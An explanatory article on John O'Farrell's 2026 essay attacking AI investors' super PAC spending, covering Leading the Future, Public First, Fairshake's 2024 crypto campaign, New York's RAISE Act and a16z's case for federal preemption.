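# John O'Farrell's criticism of the AI industry's political spending

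## Who John O'Farrell is and how super PACs work

John O'Farrell is an Irish engineer turned venture capitalist who spent nearly fifteen years at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a firm that invests in young technology companies. On June 11, 2026, The New York Times published his guest essay, *We Can’t Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*. In it, he accused former partners and other investors in artificial intelligence of using election money to scare politicians away from regulating the technology, and predicted they would fail. The money goes through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. O'Farrell's main target was Leading the Future, a super PAC network that launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation of AI under one national standard. He also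 objected to spending by Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has large backing from the AI company Anthropic.

O'Farrell comes from Dublin and studied electronic engineering at University College Dublin, according to UNICEF USA's *John O’Farrell*, a profile from his time on the charity's national board. He moved to America in 1984 to attend Stanford's business school. He worked at Telecom Ireland, the telephone company U S WEST and the internet provider Excite@Home, and ran business development at Opsware and Silver Spring Networks, according to The Org's career listing, *John O’Farrell*. He says he played a leading role in three start-ups. In August 2010 he became the first general partner at a16z who was not one of its founders. General partners choose investments and share in the profits. O'Farrell's investments included the messaging company Slack.

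O'Farrell resigned from Andreessen Horowitz in May 2025, according to the Times's note under his essay. In CNBC's report on the essay, *Former Andreessen Horowitz partner criticizes VC firm's anti-AI regulation efforts*, Ashley Capoot also wrote that he left in 2025, after nearly 15 years. That matches the fourteen years and nine months between August 2010 and his resignation. A later summary of a Futurism article, *Former Andreessen Horowitz Partner John O'Farrell Quits, Criticizes Tech Industry's AI Hype*, gives the date only as "in May," which anyone reading it in June 2026 would take to mean May 2026.

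O'Farrell resigned three months before Leading the Future launched, so he cannot have left over its campaign, contrary to a popular reading of the essay. The headline of Wilkins's Futurism article, *Andreessen Horowitz Partner Quit Firm*, for example, describes him as leaving "horrified" at what his old colleagues were doing. He was still at the firm when it began giving to candidates, when its founders came out in support of Donald Trump, and when it helped pay for the cryptocurrency industry's election spending in 2024. Theodore Schleifer reported in The New York Times in May 2026 that O'Farrell had left over political disagreements with the founders, which fits this timeline. O'Farrell gives no reason for leaving in the essay and writes that none of his criticism is personal, so the account of his motive rests on Schleifer's reporting.

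Andreessen Horowitz at some point listed O'Farrell on its website as an advisory partner, so he may have stepped back from a full partner's duties before he resigned. He still holds investments in the firm's funds, with significant positions in AI and crypto, so he stands to profit if the political spending works as its donors hope.

### The firm's turn to politics

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded their firm in 2009. It now manages more than $100 billion and has backed companies such as Meta, Lyft and Airbnb, according to Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. The firm's campaign giving in its present form dates from December 14, 2023, when Horowitz announced in a blog post, *Politics and the Future*, that the firm would "for the first time" support candidates. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz to Back Pro-Tech Political Candidates* (2023) reported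 the announcement the same day.

Horowitz argued that good regulation can help an industry, as it did with the internet in the 1990s, and that bad regulation can kill one, as he thinks it did with nuclear power. In his view, start-ups need their own voice in Washington because the largest technology companies, which already have lobbyists there, want to protect their monopolies. The firm would therefore judge every candidate on technology alone. "We are non-partisan, one issue voters," Horowitz wrote, and he promised that every penny would go to helping like-minded candidates or opposing hostile ones. He wrote that government may require AI to behave within the law but should not regulate "math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs are the arithmetic operations a computer performs in training a model. He therefore accepts rules on what AI does but not on how developers build it, a distinction that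 comes up again in the fight over state laws.

Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future*, published just after the announcement, described a split among venture capitalists over whether AI needed rules of its own. Firms including General Catalyst had drawn up voluntary guidelines for responsible AI with feedback from the Commerce Department. Andreessen publicly replied "Absolutely not" to their pledge.

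In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz published *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), which called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups and declared the subject "a first class political issue". Later that month they released a video endorsing Trump, Fortune (2024) reported. Both men said that they had long been Democrats, and Horowitz expected to lose friends over the endorsement. They said they were applying the one-issue test and that Trump was better for start-ups. A partner who disagreed might find it hard to distinguish supporting a technology policy from supporting a party. The firm and its founders gave about $63 million in the 2024 election cycle, according to a New York Times count that Coinlive relayed, and the day after the election the firm gave over $23 million more to crypto super PACs. By May 2026 they were the largest known donors of the midterm cycle.

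### How a super PAC works

Super PACs date from 2010 and rest on two court rulings. Until then, federal law treated any group that took in or spent more than $1,000 a year on federal elections as a political committee, and an individual could give such a committee no more than $5,000 a year.

In January 2010 the Supreme Court ruled in Citizens United v. FEC (the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law) that corporations could spend without limit on election advertising that is independent of a candidate. The justices reasoned that such spending does not corrupt, so preventing corruption cannot justify a cap on it. The legal term for it is "independent expenditure", which means spending that expressly urges voters to elect or defeat a particular federal candidate and is not made in concert with, or at the request or suggestion of, the candidate, the campaign or a party.

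A nonprofit named SpeechNow wanted to collect money from individuals and spend it only on independent expenditures, so it asked the courts to lift the $5,000 limit. On March 26, 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington agreed. As the FEC (2010) summarized the reasoning, if independent spending does not corrupt, then gifts to a group that only spends independently "cannot corrupt or create the appearance of corruption" either, and the government has no ground for capping them. Limits on gifts to candidates themselves stayed in force. The Institute for Free Speech's *What You Need To Know About SpeechNow* (2017) traces super PACs to the SpeechNow ruling, and is right about the mechanics, though people usually blame or credit Citizens United. Later in 2010, the FEC advised that these committees could also take unlimited money from corporations, which is why a16z can give as a firm and its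 founders can give again as individuals.

This structure depends on the premise that a politician owes nothing for help that nobody arranged. The ban on coordination stops a super PAC from planning its ads with a campaign, but the super PAC can still announce publicly what it wants from Congress, and candidates can read the announcement.

The appeals court upheld the disclosure rules, reasoning that the public has an interest in knowing who is paying for speech about a candidate. A super PAC must register with the FEC, keep records and file periodic reports that list its donors. It must report large ad purchases within 48 hours, or 24 hours in the last weeks before a vote. Donor lists come out more slowly. Although reporters named Leading the Future's main backers as soon as it launched in August 2025, the filings showing how much each had given did not come out until January 30, 2026. Bloomberg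 Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) then reported that the two founders had put in $12.5 million apiece.

Donors who want to work with both parties usually set up a parent committee that collects the money and passes it to two affiliates. Leading the Future has Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans; Public First has Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. None of the four affiliates has AI in its name. A Democrat watching an ad before a primary sees a Democratic-sounding name, and has to look up the affiliate, then the parent, then the parent's donors to learn that the money came from technology investors who also fund Republicans.

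Even that search can fail, because some nonprofits, which political writers call dark money groups, may spend on politics without naming their donors. Such a group can buy ads itself or give to a super PAC, whose report then lists the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's own donors. *Cryptobros United*, a study of the 2024 elections by the consumer group Public Citizen, cites $162 million in dark money by the time of writing and notes that any tally of an industry's giving from public filings is an undercount as a result. The same caution applies to every total for the AI industry.

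### Fairshake in 2024

The model for Leading the Future was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. Its main funders included the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and a16z. It had a Republican affiliate, Defend American Jobs, and a Democratic one, Protect Progress. Fairshake had raised over $200 million by October 2024. Crypto companies made almost half of all corporate donations to PACs in that election cycle, according to a New Yorker article by Charles Duhigg cited in Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024).

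Fairshake's first big target was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman from California who was running for the Senate. In February 2024 it spent about $10 million against her, mostly on attack ads that didn't mention cryptocurrency. The writer Molly White found that in one of them, Fairshake criticized Porter for accepting contributions of $500, $2,000 and $2,900 from executives at a pharmaceutical company. Porter lost the primary to Adam Schiff.

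The largest sum, about $40 million from Defend American Jobs, went to the Senate race in Ohio. Sherrod Brown, the Democratic incumbent, chaired the committee that oversees banking and had talked about fraud and theft in the crypto business. The ads promoted his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, a car dealer who had founded a blockchain company, though people often describe the money as spent "against Brown". The group spent nearly all of it between mid-August and mid-September, according to Sludge (2024). The ads dealt with Moreno's family and his Trump-like views on energy. None of them mentioned crypto, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Brown had led by six points before the campaign and lost in November.

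The simplest explanation for why a single-issue group pays for ads on other subjects is that few voters choose a senator over cryptocurrency, so an ad meant to move votes has to be about something they care about more. The policy message is for other politicians, who don't need a television ad to receive it. The Nerd Reich's *Crypto's strategy of lies and terror* quotes a person familiar with Fairshake, who told Duhigg that the group would help friends of crypto, and "if you are anti we will tear you apart." Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a critic, gave the same reading in Bloomberg's *Crypto’s Political Money Cannon Still Has Millions to Deploy* (2024), describing Fairshake's offer to lawmakers as "Support us and we'll stay out of your race."

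The best evidence for this is Nevada's Senate race. Fairshake stayed out of it, yet both candidates added friendly language about crypto to their websites. A person who knew Fairshake's operations told Bloomberg that its backers counted that as a success, whether the candidates wanted money or only wanted to avoid an attack. No rule applied, because no money had changed hands and nobody needed to coordinate.

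It is harder to say how much Fairshake's ads affected election results. Brown was defending a seat in a state that Trump won easily. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* reported that the main Fairshake committee spent about $41 million across 29 races, and that the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC and its employees spent about $32 million in those same races. Some people in the crypto industry privately wondered whether Fairshake had built its reputation by following AIPAC into races, and noted that Porter was not an obvious enemy of crypto. Fairshake says it picks candidates by their stance on digital assets. But a politician deciding whether to oppose the industry can't tell which of its defeated opponents would have lost anyway, so Fairshake's reputation may be enough to deter opposition.

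Another insider, the Silicon Valley investor and Fairshake donor Ron Conway, had objected before O'Farrell did. When he learned that the group would back Moreno, he wrote to Andreessen, to Coinbase's chief executive and to others. "How short sighted and stupid can you possibly be," he asked, and said he would stop giving. Conway's complaint was narrower than O'Farrell's. He wanted the Democrats to hold their Senate seat in Ohio.

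The people who ran the crypto campaign brought its method to AI. Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for Fairshake in 2024, became one of the two leaders of Leading the Future. When the new group launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it hoped to match Fairshake's success. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants to limit election spending, also finds in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that the AI donors are "closely tracking" the crypto model.

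### The RAISE Act

Leading the Future first targeted Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, because he co-authored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the final version follows an existing California law in most respects. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The law firm Wiley lists those duties in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.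 The act defines this as a material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than fifty people or to over $1 billion in damage, through such means as a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from their own internal use of models every three months. Every frontier developer must publish a report before releasing a new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens cannot sue under the act. These provisions don't require a license to train or release a model, but the act does decide whom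 to regulate by counting computing operations, the kind of rule Horowitz had ruled out in 2023.

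## What the essay argues

O'Farrell begins with his arrival in America in 1984, the year Apple ran a Super Bowl ad in which an athlete hurls a sledgehammer into Big Brother's screen. IBM dominated computing then, and he took the ad to mean that technology could break up concentrated power. He thinks the following decades mostly proved this right, because the internet, the iPhone and cloud computing let newcomers win on merit in an industry that welcomed open debate. Now, he writes, people inside Silicon Valley are endangering that tradition. He judges the industry by its own description of itself, which helps explain why he is so critical of AI investors while being so positive about AI.

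O'Farrell also argues that AI needs an open national debate because it could do both great good and great harm. It could raise productivity and help cure cancer, but it could also put millions out of work, add to biological dangers, and concentrate wealth even more than in the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century era of American industrial fortunes. Unions, child safety advocates, civil rights groups, economists and AI companies have begun to discuss these issues, but he thinks politicians mostly haven't. He says the country lacks legislators who are "informed enough, and independent enough" to turn the discussion into lasting policy, and he thinks industry leaders should help more legislators learn about AI.

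O'Farrell writes that some of his friends and former partners have adopted the method the crypto industry used in 2024. He names a16z as a large contributor to Fairshake and a founder of the newer group Leading the Future. He says the newer group's other donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI; Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir; and the AI company Perplexity. He believes the donors mean to frighten lawmakers. His example is the campaign against Alex Bores, in which ads costing $6 million barely mentioned AI and one attacked Bores over supposed work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. O'Farrell reads this as a warning to every other legislator: "Touch A.I. regulation, and we will come for you, too."

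O'Farrell objects to the AI industry's political spending for two reasons. First, he thinks it is wrong. "Huge political spending is toxic to our democracy," he writes, because it distorts elections and won't produce thoughtful policy. Second, he thinks it won't work. He says Americans already believe the wealthy have rigged the system and are worried about AI. He expects them to get angrier when they learn that a few billionaires are spending nine-figure sums to head off regulation, and candidates who accept the industry's help may look beholden to it. He gives no polling figures himself, but links to a March 2026 presentation by the polling firm Blue Rose Research and a Wall Street Journal article about an American "rebellion" against AI to support his account of the public mood.

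The essay closes with better uses for the money, above all in teaching politicians and the public about AI.

### Facts, motives and predictions

Most of the essay's factual claims are about who gave money, how much, and where it went, and anyone can check these against campaign filings. Two of the claims need care even before anyone checks the filings.

O'Farrell writes that the crypto industry "successfully neutered" efforts to regulate it by spending on the 2024 elections. The spending is documented, but "successfully" implies that it caused the outcome, and Fairshake's effect on the election results is uncertain. The claim may still be right, since a politician can back down even if no ad changed a vote, but it needs evidence about politicians' behavior as well as election results.

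O'Farrell also describes Public First as backed by "executives from Anthropic and others", which understates the company's role. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who founded Public First, says Anthropic itself pledged $20 million after the network had raised its first $30 million, according to The Information's *How One Silicon Valley Congressman is Trying Get AI Mega Money Out*.

O'Farrell is less consistent about motive than his most quoted line suggests. Near the beginning he states flatly that AI's most powerful players raised their money to forestall a serious debate. Several paragraphs later he writes that Leading the Future's aim is, "in my view, to intimidate politicians", and later still that the billionaires are "apparently" trying to stop debates about regulation. The two hedged versions are the accurate ones, because he is inferring the motive. He was a partner at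 a16z while it was paying for Fairshake, which makes his conclusion notable, but he cites no meeting, message or remark from those years. His case rests on information available to any newspaper reader in June 2026.

O'Farrell relies on the fact that the ads hardly mention AI, which is weak evidence that the group wanted to intimidate anyone. A group that wanted only to beat Bores would also choose a subject that Democratic primary voters care about, and immigration enforcement suits that purpose far better than safety reports from AI developers. The choice of target is better evidence, because six million dollars is a lot to spend on one of 435 House seats unless the donors hope other legislators will notice. But they might simply have thought that Bores, who knows about AI, would be an unusually effective opponent in Congress. Public statements by the group's leaders would help to settle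 what they intended. Whether lawmakers have gone quiet is a separate question, because an attempt to scare them could fail, and spending meant only to beat Bores could still scare them.

O'Farrell's main prediction is that the industry's "attempted political infiltration" will fail. He sets no date and doesn't define failure. Failure could mean that the industry's candidates lose, that regulation passes anyway, or that voters turn against the industry, and one of these can happen without the others. For example, a super PAC might defeat a candidate it opposes but make AI a bigger issue in the process. The sentences around the prediction are mostly about voters, so he probably expects the spending to cause a backlash. Testing this would require finding out whether voters who learn about the AI money turn against the candidates it helps, and whether those candidates do worse than they would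 have done without it. The second is harder to test because we can't observe the same election without the spending.

O'Farrell also writes about candidates who "accept" the industry's spending, but a super PAC can run ads whether or not the candidate wants them. A candidate can at most disown the ads, so some of the candidates who face the risk he describes will have had no say in the spending.

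O'Farrell's accusation that the industry's money frightens legislators is in some tension with his prediction that voters will punish politicians who side with it. Legislators have little reason to fear the money if that backlash is coming, and if they are right to fear it, the spending works. He can hold both views only if politicians are misjudging the voters, or if the fear comes first and the backlash later. His argument depends on a premise he never quite spells out, that ordinary people care about AI in a way they don't care about crypto. Fairshake could spend $40 million in Ohio with little risk that voters would revolt over digital assets. Scott Wiener, a California state senator who wrote AI legislation and ran in 2026 for Nancy Pelosi's House seat, offered some support for the premise when he told The Information that for a time people were asking him about AI more than about Gaza.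 But he was running in San Francisco, where voters hear more about AI than almost anyone.

### What the summaries leave out

The essay is milder than much of the coverage. O'Farrell doesn't complain about hype in it, although Wilkins wrote in Futurism that he chastised his old colleagues for putting "AI hype before the common good". He says he is convinced that technology can be a force for good, and he treats AI as the best example. Capoot reported that O'Farrell called the thwarting of AI regulation a "huge mistake", but in the essay those words directly follow a sentence about creating political committees to defeat some candidates and promote others. He objects to how his former partners fight regulation and leaves room for fighting it by other means.

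O'Farrell shares some of the industry's worry about regulation. He concedes that bad rules could hobble a transformative technology and that politicians have made some ill-informed attempts at writing them. Horowitz gave much the same reason when a16z started supporting candidates in 2023. But O'Farrell disagrees about the remedy, arguing that the industry should engage seriously and earn trust.

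O'Farrell says little about policy, which a reader of the summaries could also miss. He doesn't say which rules he wants or ask for any change to campaign finance law. He takes no position on the RAISE Act or on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. A reader could therefore agree with him and still oppose every AI bill now under discussion. He names the firm several times but never mentions Marc Andreessen or Ben Horowitz by name.

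O'Farrell's criticism of Public First gets the least attention. The network was helping Bores, and O'Farrell writes that he understands the impulse but doesn't support the move. Carson had answered this sort of objection by telling The Information, "We exist solely to thwart Leading the Future," and describing the job as keeping the democratic process open. O'Farrell's position is consistent, but telling both sides to stop doesn't help if only one does, and he doesn't say what a candidate should do who faces $6 million of attack ads and has no wealthy allies.

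He also discloses that people who want to expose the AI lobby more aggressively have approached him, and that he may give them some of his own money. No public report since June 2026 appears to have named him as a funder of such work, but this is weak evidence that he hasn't funded any, because nonprofits often don't have to identify their donors. At least two such projects exist, though nothing public connects O'Farrell to either. The advocacy group Demand Progress launched AI Money Watch, a website tracking Leading the Future's campaign spending, the day before the essay came out (*New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending*, 2026). Molly White runs Tech Influence Watch, which draws on federal filings.

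O'Farrell's disclosure matters to his forecast as well as to his interests. He predicts that the backlash will grow as voters find out about the money, and he is considering paying to help inform them, so he might help make his own prediction come true. That would be legitimate, but it means the forecast depends partly on somebody running a campaign to expose the spending.

### Boot camps and other uses for the money

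O'Farrell wants the AI industry to sponsor university boot camps across the country for politicians, regulators, civil society groups and the general public, offering "genuine, rigorous learning" rather than promotional tours. He also suggests trials of AI in rural and underserved health care, local government and schools, and a large project to show that AI can discover a cure for cancer. He says the industry could endow policy institutes to work on job losses, the sharing of economic gains and safety, and could support international cooperation on AI risk. He doesn't estimate the cost of these proposals. Many of his links lead to work already under way, such as the National League of Cities' program on AI in local government and the federal cancer "moonshot", so much of the proposal would expand existing efforts.

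The boot camps bear most directly on O'Farrell's complaint, since they are meant for the people he says his former partners are intimidating. He models them on the one that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has held for congressional staff since 2022. According to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026), the institute pays for flights from Washington, lodging and meals. It admits only permanent, mid- to senior-level congressional staff, who must attend in person.

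Few congressional staffers attend Stanford's AI boot camp. LegiStorm's *Stanford’s AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024) used staffers' travel disclosures to count 24 participants in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, split almost evenly between the parties. Aides to the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and to the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, attended in 2024. The program for August 2026, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists 24 staffers.

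Demand for places is much larger than that. Hundreds of people applied for 28 slots in 2023, according to a report by Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post quoted in *UAE taps new help to gin up good press* (2023). Other universities have also joined in. Johns Hopkins planned a session for about 50 congressional staffers in Washington in July 2024, and Princeton held its own that spring, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024). This is the best evidence for O'Farrell's proposal, because it shows that staffers want the teaching and universities are willing to provide it, so more money would presumably fund more places.

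Reaching the people O'Farrell has in mind would require paying for a different sort of camp, because Stanford's congressional program doesn't admit members of the public, regulators or state legislators. State legislators wrote the laws that the industry is now fighting over. Stanford helped run a separate camp for the state of California in 2024.

Funding the camps is harder still. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy, provided most of the money for one of the earlier Stanford camps, according to Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*. Russell Wald, then HAI's policy director, said that his division took no corporate funding. O'Farrell wants AI companies to sponsor the camps, which would expand the Stanford model but remove one of the things that makes it credible. Companies could perhaps pay into a common fund that a university controls, but he doesn't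 discuss how to keep sponsors from influencing the syllabus.

The August 2026 program accepts no corporate money but still includes corporate speakers. It covers data, chips, safety, health care, energy, national security and law, with Stanford academics giving most of the sessions. The hour-long panel on the role of business was to feature Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, the firm whose political tactics O'Farrell wants the boot camps to replace. A senior director from Google DeepMind and the founder of another venture firm were to join him. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was scheduled to speak at the second night's dinner. Stanford HAI also scheduled more critical speakers, including Deborah Raji, who works on holding AI systems accountable, so staffers would hear several views.

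O'Farrell warns against promotional tours. The day before his essay appeared, Sludge's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026) described one sponsored by an offshoot of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. The council's lobbyists want a federal law that overrides state AI laws, limits developers' liability and makes safety standards voluntary. The council's chief executive welcomed the draft bill soon after its release, but Public Citizen's J.B. Branch attacked it for stripping states of their power to respond to harm.

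Companies have also helped pay for congressional staff. A news story reposted on the forum belfry.rip reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia gave substantial support to a program that places AI fellows in Congress through a scientific association. The person who posted it approved, because people who don't know what TikTok is shouldn't make rules for AI. This is a fair point and close to O'Farrell's own. Congress needs expertise, and much of it is in the industry or depends on the industry's money.

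These cases show that sponsors and speakers get time with the staffers who write the law, while an opponent without the same money has to find another way to reach them. None of the cases shows that a sponsor changed anyone's mind, since the council and the bill's drafters may have agreed before the trips.

Even excellent, wholly independent teaching would settle only part of the dispute. Will Burns, one of the staffers on Stanford's 2026 list, works for the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte on bills for a national AI framework, including preemption. Another, Daniel Park, advises the Republican senator Josh Hawley and is especially interested in AI alignment and control, the problem of keeping AI systems to human purposes. Both could learn everything on the program and still disagree about whether states should be free to regulate AI. Bores, whom Leading the Future made its first target,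 already had technical knowledge as a former Palantir engineer. Education can prevent badly drafted rules, and O'Farrell is right that there have been some, but it can't settle who should bear the risks of AI or which government should set the limits. O'Farrell wants legislators to be independent as well as informed, and a boot camp can only help with the second.

O'Farrell's proposal that donors fund a boot camp for lawmakers instead of attack ads makes sense if donors fear clumsy laws, as he grants. But he also accuses them of wanting to frighten lawmakers, and a boot camp would not do that.

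His other suggestions have less to do with regulation. Better clinics or a cancer drug might well improve the public's opinion of AI, and of the companies in which O'Farrell still holds investments, but they wouldn't show what the rules should be. The policy institutes he proposes are more relevant to regulation. He says the industry should endow them, which is better than yearly grants because a sponsor can't threaten to withhold money it has already given. But founders can still choose the first directors and the questions the institutes study.

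### Reception

Approval came from people who already distrusted the big venture firms. Wilkins called O'Farrell's break with his old colleagues "laudable". In September, the technology writer Anil Dash, who has raised tens of millions of dollars in venture capital as a start-up chief executive, cited the essay in *VC isn't VC anymore* (Dash, 2026), a long attack on the largest firms. He wrote that public criticism of a16z by a former partner is rare because the firm has a reputation for punishing disloyalty. If he is right, the silence of other partners is poor evidence of whether they agree with O'Farrell.

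The essay's closest thing to a political endorsement came from Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman whose district covers the heart of Silicon Valley. A profile of him in The Information on June 13, 2026 quoted the essay and presented O'Farrell as echoing his view. In early April, Liccardo's staff had learned from a reporter that Leading the Future was about to endorse him. They texted the group that he would take the endorsement but didn't want its money. "So there's nobody who can say, 'Sam's doing their bidding,'" he explained. But a coalition of child safety and technology watchdog groups called on him and several other lawmakers to reject the endorsement too, San José Spotlight reported.

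Liccardo's complaint is narrower than O'Farrell's. He objects to the size of the sums, mainly because he thinks they put voters off, but not to technology donors' money as such. His own committee, Innovation for Good, brings Democrats from competitive districts to Silicon Valley to meet about 50 donors at a time, and each candidate can raise about $50,000. Its donors include employees of Google, Oracle and OpenAI, and none may give it more than $5,000. He and the committee had raised about $1.1 million for other candidates by June, less than a fifth of what Leading the Future had spent on the Bores race alone. Leo Schwartz explained in The Information later that month that Liccardo is betting voters won't mind technology money in amounts an ordinary well-paid engineer could afford.

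Liccardo's approach has one advantage over O'Farrell's: it already exists, and every donation is on the record. But the candidates learn about the industry from people who are giving them money at the same event, which falls short of rigorous learning. Liccardo also took little political risk in turning down Leading the Future, since he represents one of the most Democratic districts in the country. He later won his primary easily in June. Refusing would be riskier for a candidate in a close race with the other side's ads already on the air.

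Leading the Future declined an interview with The Information. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said in a statement that the group would support candidates who "reject the extreme voices and want to engage thoughtfully and substantively" on regulation. O'Farrell had accused the group of trying to silence that kind of engagement.

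## The case made by Leading the Future and its donors

Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, who run Leading the Future, present it as a late entrant to a fight that others started. At the launch in August 2025, they told The Wall Street Journal that there was "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and called their network "the counterforce". The other side had won a large victory less than two months earlier, when the Senate defeated a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in July (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The House had passed the moratorium earlier that year with support from a16z and OpenAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

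The launch followed talks between Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to a Wikipedia summary in The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*. But the launch statement, which appears in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), does not list OpenAI as a donor. Besides the donors O'Farrell names, it lists Ron Conway and Brockman's wife, Anna. Conway had quarreled with Fairshake over Ohio but evidently did not object to its method.

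The two leaders come from opposite parties. Moffatt was digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign and founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that has worked for every major Republican national committee. Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats. Besides the super PACs, they planned nonprofits that would develop policy, organize supporters, answer critics and publish scorecards on legislators. One of these, Build American AI, runs ads about legislation. The network began in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, so it meant to influence state governments as well as Congress.

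In its launch statement, the network promised to oppose policies that stifle innovation or help China overtake America in AI, "and those who support that agenda". It said its election spending aimed "to reshape the political environment around innovation policy". This is better evidence of the motive O'Farrell describes than any ad's content, because it shows that the founders wanted to affect more than the races they entered, though it doesn't show that they wanted to frighten anyone. Environmental groups and gun owners' groups also grade legislators and campaign against the ones they dislike, and most people would call that ordinary politics.

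### The argument for one national standard

The donors' main policy argument is that differing state laws could hurt small companies more than large ones. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, a16z argues that a start-up that has to change its product for a new state law must take engineers away from building and selling it, while a large company has far more engineers and lawyers to make the same change. Complying therefore takes a bigger share of a small company's resources, and each additional state with different rules adds to that share. The firm concludes that a patchwork of state laws may burden large platforms but could "cripple Little Tech", its name for start-ups. In *Preemption, Explained*, it adds that the laws of states such as Texas, California, Florida and New York might conflict as well as differ.

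In 2025 all fifty states introduced AI legislation and 38 of them adopted about a hundred measures, according to a letter to congressional leaders that Yvette Clarke's office (2025) published. Clarke, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, cited the figures to argue against preemption, because the laws would be lost.

The firm also objects to a single state making rules for everyone. A developer can't easily build one model for New York and another for Ohio, so the strictest large state may in practice decide how companies build models for the whole country. Voters elsewhere have no say in that. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that the Constitution already limits such laws through the dormant Commerce Clause, which restrains states from burdening trade across state lines even where Congress hasn't acted. If courts agreed, they could strike down some of these laws without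 help from Congress, but litigation would take years and might fail.

The third argument is about China. In February 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, a16z's Matt Perault said in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025) that America was at "a Sputnik moment" and couldn't compete under a patchwork of state laws. McCune wrote at the launch of Leading the Future that without the right policies "we risk ceding the future of AI". Lonsdale described Alex Bores as a "random legislator" trying to "make us lose to China", according to Common Dreams' *AI Money Watch*.

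In a debate in Congress, I would separate these arguments because they support different laws. The China argument is a reason to avoid rules that greatly slow American developers, whichever government makes them. It gives little reason to oppose a state law that mostly requires developers to publish documents and report accidents, unless someone can show that the law would cause a serious delay.

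The argument about small companies fits some state laws much better than others. Very few start-ups have to worry about the RAISE Act because of its thresholds for revenue and computing power. They are more likely to run into state rules on how people use AI, such as in hiring or in chatbots for children. Yet a16z's plan would let states keep most of those rules while removing the ones that mainly bind large developers, so small companies would still face many differing state rules. The firm could fairly reply that training gets cheaper, so a threshold that only the largest companies reach today may apply to start-ups later.

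### What the standard would require

*A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* is a16z's fullest statement of what it wants. Its nine parts include several real obligations. People who used AI to commit fraud or to discriminate in housing would face the same laws as people who did so without it, and prosecutors would get more money and expertise to bring such cases. Children under 13 could use AI services only with a parent's consent. If a provider knows that a user is between 13 and 17, it would have to offer parents controls over content, privacy and hours of use, and tell the child that the system is not a human or a licensed therapist. Providers would also need procedures for users who talk about suicide.

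The firm asks for much less from the companies that build models. Developers of the more powerful base models would disclose who built the model, when they released it, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, the kinds of input and output it handles, its languages and its terms of service. Most companies publish nearly all of this already. The firm suggests that a federal office could test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a biological attack or evading human control, but doesn't propose letting it block a release. The proposal also leaves out two of the RAISE Act's requirements, that developers publish a plan for preventing catastrophes and that they report serious incidents.

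Under the roadmap, Congress would take the lead in regulating how companies develop models. States could still enforce their own laws on consumer protection, civil rights, children's safety and mental health, and hear lawsuits over injuries. In 2023, Horowitz drew the same distinction between building AI and using it. a16z does not oppose all regulation, but it proposes very little about what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe, which is the question that divides it from Bores.

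Leading the Future's position is vaguer than its largest backer's. Vlasto explained it most fully in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), published four weeks after O'Farrell's essay. The article doesn't mention O'Farrell, but Vlasto's answers are relevant to his accusation. Vlasto said the network wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" and denied that it opposes state laws, pointing out that it supports the final RAISE Act. It had opposed Bores largely because he pushed for a stricter version of the act. Governor Hochul later got lawmakers to weaken the reporting rules and penalties.

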